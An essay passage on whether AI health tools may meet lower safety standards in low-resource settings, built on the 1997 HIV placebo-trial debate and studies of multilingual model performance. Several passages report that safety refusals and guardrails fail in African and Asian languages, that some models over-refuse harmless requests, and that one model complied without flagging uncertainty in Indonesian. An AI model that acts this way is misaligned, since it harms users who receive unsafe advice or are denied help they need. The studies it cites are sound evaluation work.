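# Can AI safety standards legitimately differ between wealthy and low-resource settings?

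## The HIV trials that started the double-standard debate, and the question for AI

The safety standard of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the testing, safeguards, human oversight and means of redress it must have before and during use. Safeguards are measures that limit harm in use, such as refusing dangerous requests or handing hard cases to a human. Developers, donors and governments sometimes accept a lower standard in a low-resource setting than the same system would have to meet in a wealthy country. Low-resource settings are places where money, trained staff, infrastructure or regulatory capacity is scarce, including underserved parts of wealthy countries. Whether a lower standard is permissible there is a fairly new question for AI, but medical ethicists have debated similar differences for longer.

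Suppose a developer builds a health adviser on a language model. A user describes her symptoms by phone, and the system suggests a likely cause, what she can do at home and whether she should travel to a clinic. The developer could not release it in a wealthy country, because nobody has tested it on patients and no clinician checks its advice. A health ministry in a poorer country still asks for it, for districts that have no doctor, where people now ask the owner of the drug shop or nobody. If the ministry decides against the adviser, some of them may die of conditions that a mediocre tool would have caught. If it accepts, poor patients will face a risk that richer countries refuse to impose on their own citizens, and the developer will find the system's faults through the harm it does to those patients. The lower standard is a double standard if nothing justifies the difference in treatment,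 and people disagree about what would justify it.

Doctors, officials and activists fought over double standards in 1997, in a dispute about trials of a drug that keeps pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Bayer (1998), in *Racist exploitation or exploitation of racism?*, remarked that people known for defending the rights of research subjects stood on both sides.

### Protocol 076 and the sixteen trials after it

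In April 1991 researchers began enrolling pregnant women with HIV in a trial named ACTG 076, after the AIDS Clinical Trials Group and the trial's protocol number. By the end of 1993 they had enrolled 477. They randomly assigned each woman to receive either the drug zidovudine, also called AZT, or a placebo, an inert treatment that looks the same. The women on placebo were the control group, used to show what happens without zidovudine. Neither the women nor their doctors knew who was taking which.

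Under the demanding regimen, the mother took zidovudine by mouth five times a day for the later part of her pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour, and the baby then took it every six hours for six weeks. Connor, Sperling and colleagues (1994), in *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine*, estimated that 8.3 percent of the babies in the zidovudine group had HIV at 18 months, against 25.5 percent in the placebo group. This was a reduction of about two thirds, or roughly one infection prevented for every six women treated. The numbers were small (13 infected babies in the zidovudine group and 40 in the placebo group), so the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 41 to 82 percent, but chance was a very poor explanation for a gap that large. A monitoring board stopped the trial early. The US health institutes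 behind the trial announced the result on 21 February 1994, according to the weekly report of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The regimen soon became the normal treatment in the United States.

Most women with HIV lived where nobody could pay for the long course of treatment. Thurman (1998), in *White House AIDS Czar Hails New Treatment to Reduce Mother-to-Child Transmission*, gave its price as $800 and called the intravenous doses virtually impossible in most developing nations. Briefing papers that Thurman's office circulated in the White House in May 1997 put that sum at 80 times the yearly health budget per person in many of the countries concerned. Women would also have had to reach a clinic early in pregnancy and take an HIV test, but most saw no health worker before delivery. Most would then breast-feed, unlike the women in ACTG 076, and breast milk can carry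 the virus.

In June 1994 the World Health Organization (WHO) called researchers and health officials to Geneva. They recommended the 076 regimen for industrialised countries and an immediate search for something simpler for the rest, and they advised that placebo trials would give valid answers fastest. Sixteen trials in developing countries followed. Some tested shorter courses of zidovudine, and others tested vitamin A, vaginal washing during labour or an antibody preparation. By Bayer's count, fifteen of the sixteen used placebos. The CDC or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded nine of those, other governments funded five and the United Nations AIDS programme funded one. According to Treatment Action Group's *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics and Pave Way for Prevention* (1998), the sixteen trials involved more than 17,000 women in eleven countries, most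 of them African. In fifteen of the trials, some or all of the women went without any antiretroviral drugs, the medicines that act against HIV.

### The case against the placebo groups

The public attack began in April 1997 with Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos*, addressed to Donna Shalala, the US health secretary. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, two doctors at the American consumer group, led the campaign. According to the letter, as many as 1,002 newborns would die of avoidable infections in the nine US-funded trials.

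That September, Lurie and Wolfe made their argument in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It depends on equipoise, or real uncertainty among experts about which of the compared options is better. Without equipoise, a researcher who assigns patients at random knowingly gives some of them the worse treatment. Lurie and Wolfe argued that after ACTG 076, no expert could honestly doubt that a shorter course of zidovudine would work better than nothing. Nobody knew how much less effective a short course would be than the long one. To find out, they proposed an equivalence trial, which tests whether a new option is worse than a proven one by more than a stated margin, and in which every woman gets an active drug. Bayer noticed how far this moved the dispute from morals to method. The proposal assumed that researchers could find a short course about as good as the long one, but at least one AIDS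 scientist, Jeffrey Laurence, thought the cheaper courses were certain to do worse.

Angell (1997), the journal's executive editor, went further in an editorial in the same issue, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She argued that researchers are responsible for everyone in a trial, including the control group, and that once an effective treatment exists, the control group must get the best one known. She took this from the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for research on human beings. She thought the seemingly slight change from "best" to "local" in the code would open the way to research on poor people that the sponsors could never carry out at home. She also didn't think consent was enough to justify such research, because researchers have so much more knowledge and authority than their subjects.

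People remembered Angell's comparison of the HIV trials to the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor African-American men with untreated syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. The investigators deceived the men and continued the study long after penicillin became available. Two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over the comparison, according to *Clinical trials in developing countries* (Studdert and Brennan, 1998). Bayer also thought it unfair, because the women in the HIV trials had given consent, however imperfect, and the men in Tuskegee had gone without a treatment that their own society could easily afford. He was right about the deception, but Angell's narrower point still holds, because defenders of both studies used the same excuse, that the participants would have gone untreated anyway.

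Much of that excuse's appeal comes from the two meanings of "standard of care". The phrase can mean the treatment that patients do receive or the treatment that they should receive. US officials defended the placebo groups on the ground that they matched the local standard of care. This was true in the first sense, since most pregnant women with HIV in the host countries received nothing to protect their babies. But it justifies a placebo only if well-funded foreign researchers owe poor patients no more than they already get, which was the point in dispute.

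Angell was less absolute than her reputation in this debate suggests. The same issue of the journal carried a trial from Uganda in which some adults with HIV got a placebo instead of drugs to prevent tuberculosis. She was willing to consider that trial defensible because experts had still doubted whether the drugs worked in people with HIV, but she rejected the defence that Ugandans normally got no such drugs.

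### The case for them

Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the NIH and the CDC, replied within weeks in *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997). They argued that a trial in a poor country should serve the people there by looking for something the country could use. The 076 regimen cost too much, and nobody had shown that it worked there. In their view, a placebo group would give a definite answer about whether a short course was safe and how well it worked in those countries.

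The logic is stronger than it may look. Suppose a trial finds the short course clearly worse than the long one. A health minister who can never afford the long course learns little from this, because she still doesn't know how much better the short course is than no treatment, which is what her patients get now. She needs to know that to decide whether to spend scarce money on it. Studdert and Brennan explain that defenders gave this point moral weight because some results lead to policies that save lives, while others only raise new questions. Defenders also expected a placebo-controlled trial to give an answer sooner and with fewer women, at a time when, by the usual estimate, a thousand babies a day were acquiring the virus.

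Varmus and Satcher left out the argument from the local standard of care, though their own agencies had relied on it that summer. In October, Bayer reports, the two directors rejected as "too simple" the claim that a woman on placebo lost nothing because she would have had no treatment anyway. Bayer thought their caution led them to pass over the real moral question of how to weigh the women in the trials against the mothers and babies who would go unprotected while a slower trial ran.

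Scientists in the host countries objected to the foreign criticism. David Ho, an AIDS researcher in New York, put their case in Time magazine, writing that Africans had designed these trials for Africans, with the participants' informed consent, and had left out the expensive regimen because they could neither pay for it nor deliver it. Edward Mbidde of Uganda called the criticism "ethical imperialism". The charge has force because Ugandan children bore the epidemic, and Ugandan scientists and review committees had judged the risk worth taking. It is fair to ask what entitled an editor in Boston to overrule them. But critics had already warned, in the open letter behind Lurie and Wolfe's article, that researchers in poor countries come from higher social classes than the women they study and may not protect them. Studdert and Brennan, who were more sympathetic to the trials' defenders, also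 noted that local researchers and officials often have their own interest in a project going ahead.

### What the trials found

Investigators dropped the placebo group from an NIH-funded trial in Ethiopia in October 1997. In February 1998 the CDC and the Thai government announced that, in a Bangkok trial, giving women zidovudine tablets for only the last three or four weeks of pregnancy and during labour had cut transmission by 51 percent. Treatment Action Group reported preliminary rates of 18.6 percent on placebo and 9.2 percent on the drug, and Thurman gave the cost of the short course as $50. The sponsors stopped using placebos there and in a sister trial in Ivory Coast, where all the women would now get the short course, and recommended the same for similar trials elsewhere. A CDC official told the BMJ that halving transmission was enough to start delivering the drug, but no reason to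 stop looking for a better treatment.

Studdert and Brennan observed that both camps claimed the Thai result proved them right. The defenders had their cheap and workable regimen within four years of ACTG 076. The critics had predicted that a short course would work better than no treatment, and it did. For every hundred women on placebo, about nine more babies were infected than in the treated group.

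A better test was already under way, also in Thailand. Lurie and Wolfe had held up this sixteenth trial, the one without a placebo group, as the model. The NIH had pressed Marc Lallemant, who led it, to include a placebo, but a review committee at Harvard rejected that design. Studdert and Brennan, who describe the decision as their own committee's, acknowledge that the committee never had to rule on what poor patients are owed, because an equivalence trial could answer the research question. The committee had also heard that something like the 076 regimen would soon be widely available in Thailand.

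Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues (2000), in *A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission*, randomly assigned 1,437 women at 27 Thai sites to four regimens. The regimens shortened the mother's treatment, the baby's, both or neither, and every mother took zidovudine by mouth during labour.

| Regimen | Mother starts | Baby treated for | Babies with HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
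| Long–long | week 28 | 6 weeks | 6.5% |
| Long–short | week 28 | 3 days | 4.7% |
| Short–long | week 35 | 6 weeks | 8.6% |
| Short–short | week 35 | 3 days | 10.5% (stopped early) |

The short–short regimen is most fairly compared with long–long among women who joined in the same period, whose transmission rate on long–long was 4.1 percent. The researchers stopped the short–short arm when they saw the gap. For the other shortened regimens, they had decided in advance to count a regimen as equivalent if the data ruled out an increase in transmission of 6 percentage points or more. Long–short met this standard easily. Short–long met it narrowly, with an upper limit of 5.3 points, and babies whose mothers started treatment late had more often been infected in the womb. Lallemant and colleagues therefore recommended long–short. They had chosen the 6-point margin by weighing extra infections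 against savings and easier delivery, so even the critics' favourite trial involved a judgement about how much protection it is acceptable to give up for a treatment that poor countries can deliver.

Public Citizen's *New England Journal of Medicine Study Proves Mother-Infant HIV Prevention Trials Could* (2000) presents the result as proof that a placebo had never been needed. Even the short–short regimen, the least effective of the four, did better than any placebo group, and Wolfe argued that using the same design elsewhere would have spared hundreds of infants. The claim is mostly persuasive for Thailand. It relies partly on placebo groups that Public Citizen had condemned, but older figures for untreated women pointed the same way. The claim is weaker for countries where mothers breast-feed, because Lallemant and colleagues enrolled only women who agreed not to. It is unclear whether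 using a placebo gave a faster answer. The placebo trial reported more than two years earlier, but it had begun recruiting 13 months earlier and had two groups to fill instead of four.

Two of the findings weaken the defenders' original premise. First, the choice had never been only between an unworkable American treatment and no treatment. The long–long regimen was a simplified version of 076 that replaced the drip with tablets and cost $174 instead of $800, and rural and provincial hospitals managed it without trouble. Second, the short–short regimen, which closely resembled the one that had looked very successful against placebo in Bangkok, left about six more babies in every hundred with HIV than the long–long regimen did.

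### Three disputes that carry over to AI

The disagreements of 1997 recur with AI, even though a release is usually not a clinical trial and the health adviser will have no placebo group.

One is about the comparator, which is what people measure a new intervention or system against. The adviser may look very good compared with the drug shop but reckless compared with a version that a clinician supervises. The Thai trials suggest that each comparison reveals something the other hides: what people gain over having nothing, and what somebody has decided they can do without relative to the best option. The trials also suggest looking for the equivalent of the $174 regimen before anyone declares the full standard unaffordable. For the adviser, that might be one nurse on a phone line who takes the dangerous cases from fifty villages.

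The next issue is consent. In the HIV trials, mothers agreed on behalf of their babies, often with no other way to get any drug, while ministries and review committees agreed on behalf of the country. These agreements all counted for something, but critics denied that any of them was enough. With the AI adviser, a ministry may sign the contract and a user may tap a button to agree, but a sick child whose mother follows bad advice has done neither.

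The last dispute is over benefit-sharing, or what the people who carried the risk get back. The history after 1998 is discouraging. South Africa supplied 52 percent of the women in one successful placebo-controlled trial, but its government then declined to fund even a pilot programme with zidovudine, as Public Citizen complained. *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research* (Landes 2005) cited WHO estimates that preventive care reached between 1 and 35 percent of people in developing countries, with the lowest coverage where the epidemic was worst. Rich countries had meanwhile reduced transmission to about 1 percent, and some of their researchers were testing whether nevirapine, a drug that had shown promise in the short-course trials, could improve their own regimens. Whether that was exploitation depends on the definition, which philosophers dispute. The developer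 of the health adviser similarly stands to gain from the errors and corrections of its first users, and could sell the improved system at home. The districts without a doctor may have no assurance that the system will keep running there after the pilot money ends.

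## Establishing what kind of release it is and which safeguards are lower

Before the health ministry can judge whether the adviser's lower standard is fair, it has to find out what kind of activity the release is and which safeguards are lower. The kind of activity matters because researchers, health services and companies have different obligations to people. An adviser that nobody has tested locally also needs a different remedy from one that makes mistakes in Hausa, or one that leaves the people it harms with nobody to complain to.

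### Research, routine service or consumer product

A release is research if its purpose is to learn something. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the latest version of the code that Angell relied on, states that the primary purpose of medical research is to generate knowledge. A release is a routine service if a ministry or clinic offers the adviser as part of its normal care, and a consumer product if a company lets anyone with a phone use it.

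Many releases fit more than one description. The ministry may think it is running a service while the developer studies every conversation to find out where the system fails. A mother with no clinic nearby may use a chatbot as her doctor even though the company sells it as a general product. Developers have a reason to pick the label that brings the fewest duties, so the ministry should judge a release by what the developer does. If the developer tracks outcomes, compares versions and uses the results to improve the system, the users bear the risks of research.

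Under the Declaration, researchers must write a protocol, a plan that covers the study's aims, risks, funding and arrangements for anyone it injures. An independent ethics committee must approve the protocol before the study begins, and international research needs approval from committees in both the sponsoring and host countries. Researchers must also monitor for harm, treat and compensate anyone they injure, and publish negative results as well as positive ones. They remain responsible for protecting participants even after participants consent.

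If the adviser is a routine service, the ministry has most of a researcher's duties, because its patients depend on it as much as participants depend on a researcher. It should watch for harm, care for the injured and report failures. It doesn't need to register a trial or recruit each patient into a study if nobody is studying them. A company selling a product has fewer of these duties, because it may never learn that a user was ill and can't treat her. But it still knows far more about the system's faults than she does, so it should look for foreseeable harm, warn her and withdraw the product if necessary. A notice that the answers are not medical advice does little to meet those duties if the company knows that people without a doctor follow the answers anyway.

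### How a release differs from a trial

The developer can fairly point out that a release deprives nobody. The women on placebo in the HIV trials went without a drug that the researchers could have given them, while the adviser's users keep whatever they had before. This weakens the case for protection, but only if the adviser doesn't draw people away from better care, such as a clinic a day's walk from home.

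The scale of a release is harder to weigh. ACTG 076 took more than two years to enrol 477 women, and a phone service could reach that many people in an afternoon. Suppose one conversation in a thousand persuades someone to stay at home with an illness that needs hospital treatment. A pilot of 500 conversations would have about a 60 percent chance of containing no such case, but a million conversations would contain about a thousand. A model also repeats the same mistake in every village until somebody corrects it, whereas drug sellers each make different ones. But the benefits and the harm done by delay also grow with the number of users. Scale therefore makes it more important to count harms during a release, but it doesn't settle whether the release should wait.

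A release usually has no protocol, but somebody has to write down in advance which results would count as failure. Developers may object that a fixed plan makes no sense for software they change every few weeks, and that they can repair a model much faster than a drug company can recall a drug. They are right about speed, but frequent changes also mean that last month's test results may be of little use in judging this month's version.

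The lack of an ethics committee is more serious, because a committee can suspend a study against the researcher's wishes and nobody has that power over most releases. But a committee's approval doesn't guarantee that a study is ethical. *A stamp of approval is not a seal of ethics* (2025), an editorial on trial design, points out that committees mainly check whether a study conforms to local law and custom, and that different committees sometimes reach different verdicts on the same protocol. A ministry's permission to release the adviser has the same limitation.

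Finally, the firm takes the physician's place without promising, as doctors do, to put the patient's health first. That promise protects patients who can't judge the treatment for themselves. The adviser's users can't judge it either, and no one is in the room to notice that a child is getting worse, so the missing promise is no reason to think the firm owes them less. If the firm won't take on the physician's duty, the ministry has to find someone else who will.

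### The rule for unproven treatments

Paragraph 37 of the Declaration lets doctors try an unproven treatment on an individual patient outside research when the approved options are inadequate or ineffective and the patient can't join a trial. The doctor must first seek expert advice, weigh the risks and benefits, and obtain informed consent. Researchers should afterwards study whether the treatment is safe and effective, and doctors should record and share data where appropriate. Nobody may use this exception to get around the protections for research participants.

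The paragraph gives the ministry some support. Under it, patients don't always have to wait for proof, and a district without a doctor is plausibly a case of inadequate options. But the World Medical Association wrote the exception for a physician who has considered an individual patient's case, and nobody will have done that for the thousands of people the adviser answers.

The condition about trials is harder to apply. The adviser's users can't join a trial because the developer hasn't organised one, and a developer who could rely on that fact would benefit from having failed to test the system. By analogy with paragraph 37, the ministry could defend a small early release while a proper study is being prepared, with records that the study can use, but the lack of a study would not justify a permanent national service.

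### Less evidence, and worse performance

The first safeguard that can be lower is the amount of evidence gathered before release. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2026), in *Designing AI tools to advance health equity*, cite a review in which every study that evaluated AI in a clinical setting took place in a high-income country, and 91 percent took place in hospitals or specialist care. The review evidently missed some work, since the paper also describes screening tools evaluated in primary care in Malawi and Bangladesh, but the imbalance is still very large. Language tests are also scarce. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, count fewer than 30 languages, out of more than 7,000 worldwide, with a comprehensive benchmark that doesn't rely on machine translation.

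A system may also perform worse on local people and in local languages. Developers train language models mostly on text from the web, and African languages make up less than 0.5 percent of the documents in FineWeb2, a major collection of non-English web text. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 81.0 in English and averaged 67.0 across 14 African languages on a set of seven tasks, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

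That model is now old, and the best current models have almost closed the gap on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports its Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, as a percentage of each model's English score.

| Model | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.3% | 96.3% |
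| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 94.0% | 87.0% |

In an earlier version of the table, Anthropic put performance in Yoruba at 46 to 79 percent of the English level and in Swahili at 65 to 90 percent, depending on the model. The two versions use different test sets, so they aren't strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large an improvement. The remaining gap is widest in Haiku, a small, cheap model of the kind a poorly funded health service is likely to use.

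In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) studied what this can mean for patients in northern Nigeria. They wrote twelve questions about malaria, tuberculosis and sickle cell disease in matched English and Hausa versions. One described a child with malaria who couldn't drink and needed urgent referral. In another, a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months asked whether to stop treatment. Stopping early encourages drug resistance. They put the questions to five models small enough to run on an ordinary computer without internet access, and to one frontier model reached through Google's Gemini service. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

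The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the frontier model went from 2.00 to 1.75. Some of the small models' failures were obvious, such as no answer or an answer in Swahili, but others were fluent, confident and wrong. The study is small, with 128 answers, and several of the local models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The second scorer also placed the small models slightly above zero in Hausa, but both scorers found a wide gap between them and the frontier model. The gap in accuracy between languages increasingly depends on which models people can afford to run, and the ministry can learn very little about a compressed model's answers in Hausa from a good result for the developer's best model in English.

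Low-resource languages can also differ a great deal from one another. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), medical experts scored Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to open-ended health questions at 0.68 in Swahili, about the same as Korean at 0.69, but only 0.54 in Yoruba. There were just 30 questions, and each language had its own experts, who may not have been equally strict.

A similar problem arises when a hospital in a poor country adopts a model from a hospital in a rich country to read scans or predict risk. A model learns the patients, equipment and record-keeping of the place its data came from. Shahid, Nisha and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* that more than 60 percent of the AI tools in use in low- and middle-income countries rely on data from high-income countries, and that locally trained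 models predict 25 to 30 percent better. They didn't grade the quality of their 60 sources, so these figures are rough.

Even an accurate model may be useless in a new setting. Susanto and colleagues mention a tool that accurately distinguished two kinds of stroke, so that an air ambulance could collect the right patients. The tool would make almost no difference in a region without helicopters.

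### Weaker safeguards

Built-in safeguards can also work less well outside English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 English prompts, but to 35 of the 375 prompts in five other languages. The rate was highest in Swahili and Bengali, at 10.7 percent. Another model judged the answers and no native speakers checked its judgments, so the exact rates are uncertain.

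Many developers add a guardrail model, a separate program that screens requests for danger. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrail models in ten African languages on pairs of harmless and harmful requests set in the same local situation. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of dangerous requests a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Nearly half of the models scored 53.1 percent or less, while tossing a coin would score about 50 percent.

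Azime and colleagues also noticed that models often failed to help with a dangerous request only because their answer was too garbled to be useful. This is poor protection, and it will disappear as the models' grammar improves. A developer who improves a model's Hausa or Twi without also training it to refuse in those languages could make it more dangerous.

Safeguards can also fail by being too strict. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in twelve South Asian languages and found that safety judgements on identical prompts agreed across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. Some models missed real dangers, and others refused harmless requests. A health adviser that won't discuss bleeding in pregnancy may hurt as many people as one that gives bad advice about it.

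Flagging uncertainty is also a safeguard. *One Model, Many Personalities*, a newsletter by hilaryan (2026), reports that Anthropic research published in July 2026 found Claude to be more rigorous in English than in Indonesian, where it does what users ask without flagging its own uncertainty.

### Oversight where there is no expert

Wealthy countries usually deal with unreliable medical AI by having a clinician check it. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people with the competence and authority to overrule them. Developers in poorer countries often agree that oversight is needed. For *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers and founders of health AI projects in 13 countries, who called human oversight indispensable. The interviews also showed a shortage of local people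 able to provide it and a heavy reliance on foreign experts.

If a rule requiring an expert to check each of the adviser's answers were enforced, the adviser could be used in the capital, where people need it least, but not in the villages. Suppose the system answers 20,000 questions a day and a clinician needs five minutes to check each one. The ministry would need more than 200 clinicians working eight-hour days to serve districts that have none. If it had that many, it could send them to see the patients instead.

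Some legal scholars would therefore move the duty of oversight from the clinician to the state, which would certify a system before use and regulate it afterwards. They base this proposal on the human right to share in the benefits of science. It removes the impossible requirement, but it needs a regulator with trained staff, who may be as scarce as doctors. Certification also can't catch an individual bad answer before a child's mother follows it.

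People could also supervise the system as a whole instead of each answer. One developer interviewed by Baka and colleagues described reviewing the AI's answers every day to see which needed reworking. This finds repeated errors, though too late for the first people they harm. A third option is for the adviser to pass dangerous cases to nurses on a phone line. Five nurses could handle the most dangerous 2 percent of its 20,000 cases. But the adviser would have to recognise those cases, and the small models in the Hausa study sometimes failed to send emergencies to hospital. The ministry should check that the adviser can do this before relying on the nurses.

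Even in a rich country, the oversight rule that the villages can't meet can be weaker in practice than on paper, because a bored or hurried clinician may approve whatever appears on the screen.

### Nobody to answer for the harm

Redress is the easiest part of the standard to overlook because its absence shows only after something has gone wrong. People injured in a trial are entitled to treatment and compensation. Shahid and colleagues found that the law often leaves it unclear whether the clinician, developer, institution or regulator is responsible for harm from medical AI. Using the AI without a clinician also removes the person a patient would most naturally blame.

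It may even be unclear what counts as harm. In the Hausa study, the two scorers disagreed on 22 of the 128 answers, nearly all of them evasive or unintelligible replies to an emergency. One scorer looked for dangerous content, while the other thought that failing to send a very sick person to hospital was itself harmful. Oladimeji and colleagues found that 38 or 25 percent of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, depending on how they treated these cases, compared with 5 percent in English. A compensation scheme would have to settle the same question, because under the narrower definition a mother whose child died after the adviser sent her a meaningless sentence would get nothing.

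### One principle or two

Once the ministry knows which safeguards are lower, it can ask whether the difference is a double standard. Macklin (2004), in *Striving for a single standard*, quotes an African bioethicist who held that double standards are never justified but that different standards are "not only permissible but also inevitable". The two are hard to tell apart. Macklin discusses an attempt by an American bioethicist, who would keep ethical principles the same everywhere, including informed consent and minimising risk, but let the research design vary. This distinction is too simple, because in 1997 critics objected to the design itself, which determined which babies went unprotected.

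Benatar and Singer (2000) argue in *A new look at international research ethics* that applying a universal principle always requires attention to circumstances, and that this isn't moral relativism, the view that right and wrong themselves depend on the culture. They also think it arbitrary to reduce the standard of care to a single element, such as which drug participants receive, when it also includes things like follow-up care and a conversation about consent in the patient's own language. They aim to "ratchet the standard upward" from what is achievable now.

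Landes regards such appeals to context as a loophole, and the risk is real, because almost any saving at poor people's expense can be presented as sensitivity to local conditions. Tellingly, Macklin admits that she couldn't find an adequate example of a legitimate different standard. *Rationally Defensible Standards for Research in Developing Countries*, Benatar's (2004) review of her book, proposed two. One was the HIV trials themselves, because many women reached a clinic too late for the full 076 regimen. This example is disputable because Thai hospitals later managed a simplified version of the regimen well.

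His other example is better. Researchers in the United States didn't have to treat their participants for malaria or tuberculosis, because other services would. Benatar argued that in a country without those services, the researchers must provide the treatment themselves. The same principle, that participants shouldn't go without care they need, requires more of researchers in the poor country. Someone who applies a principle honestly should expect local circumstances to add to their obligations sometimes. If a developer's concern for local circumstances only ever makes the release cheaper, the ministry has reason to be suspicious.

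Giving antibiotics to whole communities to reduce child deaths is a harder case. A bioethicist interviewed for *Ethical challenges in mass drug administration for reducing childhood mortality* (2022) said that nobody would recommend it in New York, where far fewer children die and there are alternatives. The same principle can apply in both places: mass treatment is worth its risks only when many children would otherwise die and nothing better is available. But a funder in the same study objected that poverty is what kills these children. The conditions that justify the lower standard may themselves be unjust, and the people who cite them may be able to change them.

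The ministry can test the developer's reasons by asking for a principle that doesn't mention any country. "Where no clinician is within reach, use the best check that is feasible" would apply equally to a remote county in a rich country. If the developer would refuse to release the adviser there, it is applying different principles to the two places. The ministry should then ask whether the facts justify each lowered safeguard. The lack of doctors explains why nobody checks every answer, but not why users have no number to call when the advice goes wrong or why nobody has tested the adviser in Hausa. A small team was able to run that kind of test with twelve pairs of questions and two scorers. Some facts also justify a higher standard than in a wealthy country. "See a doctor today" is a safe answer in a city, but in a district without a doctor the adviser also has to be right about what the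 mother should do until she reaches one.

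## Choosing what the system is compared with

The ministry now knows which safeguards are lower, but not whether people would be better or worse off with the adviser. That depends on which of four alternatives it compares the adviser with.

- No service: sick people get no advice from anyone.
- Present local care: people do what they do now, such as asking the owner of the drug shop, a neighbour or a general chatbot on a relative's phone.
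- The best care attainable locally: people get the best service that a serious effort could set up in these districts and keep running.
- The best proven option anywhere: for a disease, this is the treatment at the world's leading hospitals. For an AI system it is often the version on sale in wealthy markets, with all its testing and supervision.

A mother with a feverish child will usually ask somebody for advice, so the alternative to releasing an AI adviser is seldom nothing, though developers and donors may say it is. Comparing the adviser with nothing understates its usefulness if she would otherwise get the wrong medicine from a drug seller, and overstates it if a good health worker visits her village every week.

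### London's grid

In *For the Common Good* (2021), the philosopher Alex John London separates two questions that people had confused in the dispute over the HIV trials. The first is whether to look for the standard of care in the host community or in the world's leading hospitals. The second is whether the standard is descriptive (the care patients there get) or normative (the care informed experts think they should get). The answers combine into four possible standards.

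| | Descriptive | Normative |
|---|---|---|
| Local | What patients would get if nobody ran the trial. For most of the mothers with HIV, this was nothing. | The best option that the local health system could attain and sustain. |
| Global | What patients at leading hospitals get. In 1997 this was the 076 regimen. | The best proven treatment anywhere. This was also the 076 regimen. |

Defenders of the placebo groups used the local descriptive standard, and Angell used the global normative one. Because both global standards pointed to the same treatment, she could sound as if she wanted Ugandan researchers to follow American custom. London thinks custom would be a poor reason for choosing a treatment, and that American practice matters in Uganda only because it reflects expert judgement about what works.

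With AI, the two global standards can differ, because what people in wealthy countries get may not be the best proven option. The company may have little evidence that the version it sells there makes anyone healthier. Anyone who calls that version the best proven option should be able to cite the evidence for it.

Lurie and Wolfe objected to the local descriptive standard on the grounds that the absence of care is not a standard of care, an objection Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues (2016) repeat in *Researchers’ First Duty Is to the Participants*. "Nothing" describes the patients' situation, whereas a standard is the effective treatment that doctors should provide, even if the host country doesn't provide it to everyone. They are right that "nothing" can't be a standard, because no doctor could fall short of it. But it doesn't follow that the standard must be the best in the world, and the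 ministry still has to know what people have now in order to tell who would gain.

In *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research*, London (2001) objects that the global normative standard forbids the equivalence trial that Angell's side preferred. Experts expected the short course of zidovudine to work less well than the full regimen, so researchers running that trial would also have knowingly given some women an inferior treatment. London argues that the same problem arises for other cheap treatments. If a cheap treatment may be as good as the best one, researchers can test it in a rich country and have no reason to put the burden on poor patients. If it is probably worse, they can't ethically test it anywhere. Poor countries would then have to wait until they could afford the best treatment, either because its price fell or because they became richer.

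Angell's side could answer that the women would lose far less by getting a short course than by getting a placebo. That is a sensible reason to prefer the equivalence trial, but it depends on a judgement about how much loss is acceptable. Accepting any loss means abandoning the principle that researchers may never knowingly give a patient less than the best treatment.

The global standard would also apply to poor countries' own research. When Mbidde defended the Ugandan trials as Ugandans' own work, Carel IJsselmuiden replied in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Americans had run the Tuskegee study on Americans. He was right that local control doesn't make a study ethical. But if the global standard were correct, Uganda could never look for a second-best treatment it could afford, and London points out that nobody in the dispute wanted that.

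London defends the local normative standard. On his definition, two treatments are in equipoise in a given setting if there is credible doubt about which is better there and no third treatment is better there than either. Good results from a rich country remove that doubt only if local services could reproduce and sustain the conditions that made the treatment work. Angell had asked whether people's bodies would respond in the same way. London also considers the availability of trained staff and clean water, the time patients lose to clinic visits, and whether they will accept the treatment.

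The requirement that care be attainable protects people who lack a cheap treatment only because they are poor or oppressed. Researchers could easily give them that treatment, so the comparison should include it. The requirement that care be sustainable protects them from research designed mainly to answer a rich country's questions. London denies that this is a double standard, because he applies the same rule everywhere and only the results vary with local conditions.

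Much then depends on who decides what is attainable. London doesn't specify how hard a sponsor must press companies and governments before concluding that nothing better is possible, and a sponsor in a hurry will stop pressing early. Thai provincial hospitals provided the $174 regimen without trouble, so the placebo group in Bangkok is hard to defend by his standard. The question is harder to settle for countries where most women saw no health worker before they gave birth.

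### Lurie and Wolfe's sample sizes

Lurie and Wolfe argued that a placebo trial would not need many fewer participants than an equivalence trial, about 500 women compared with about 620. The usual sample-size formulas give the same numbers if both trials have a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of success when their assumptions are true.

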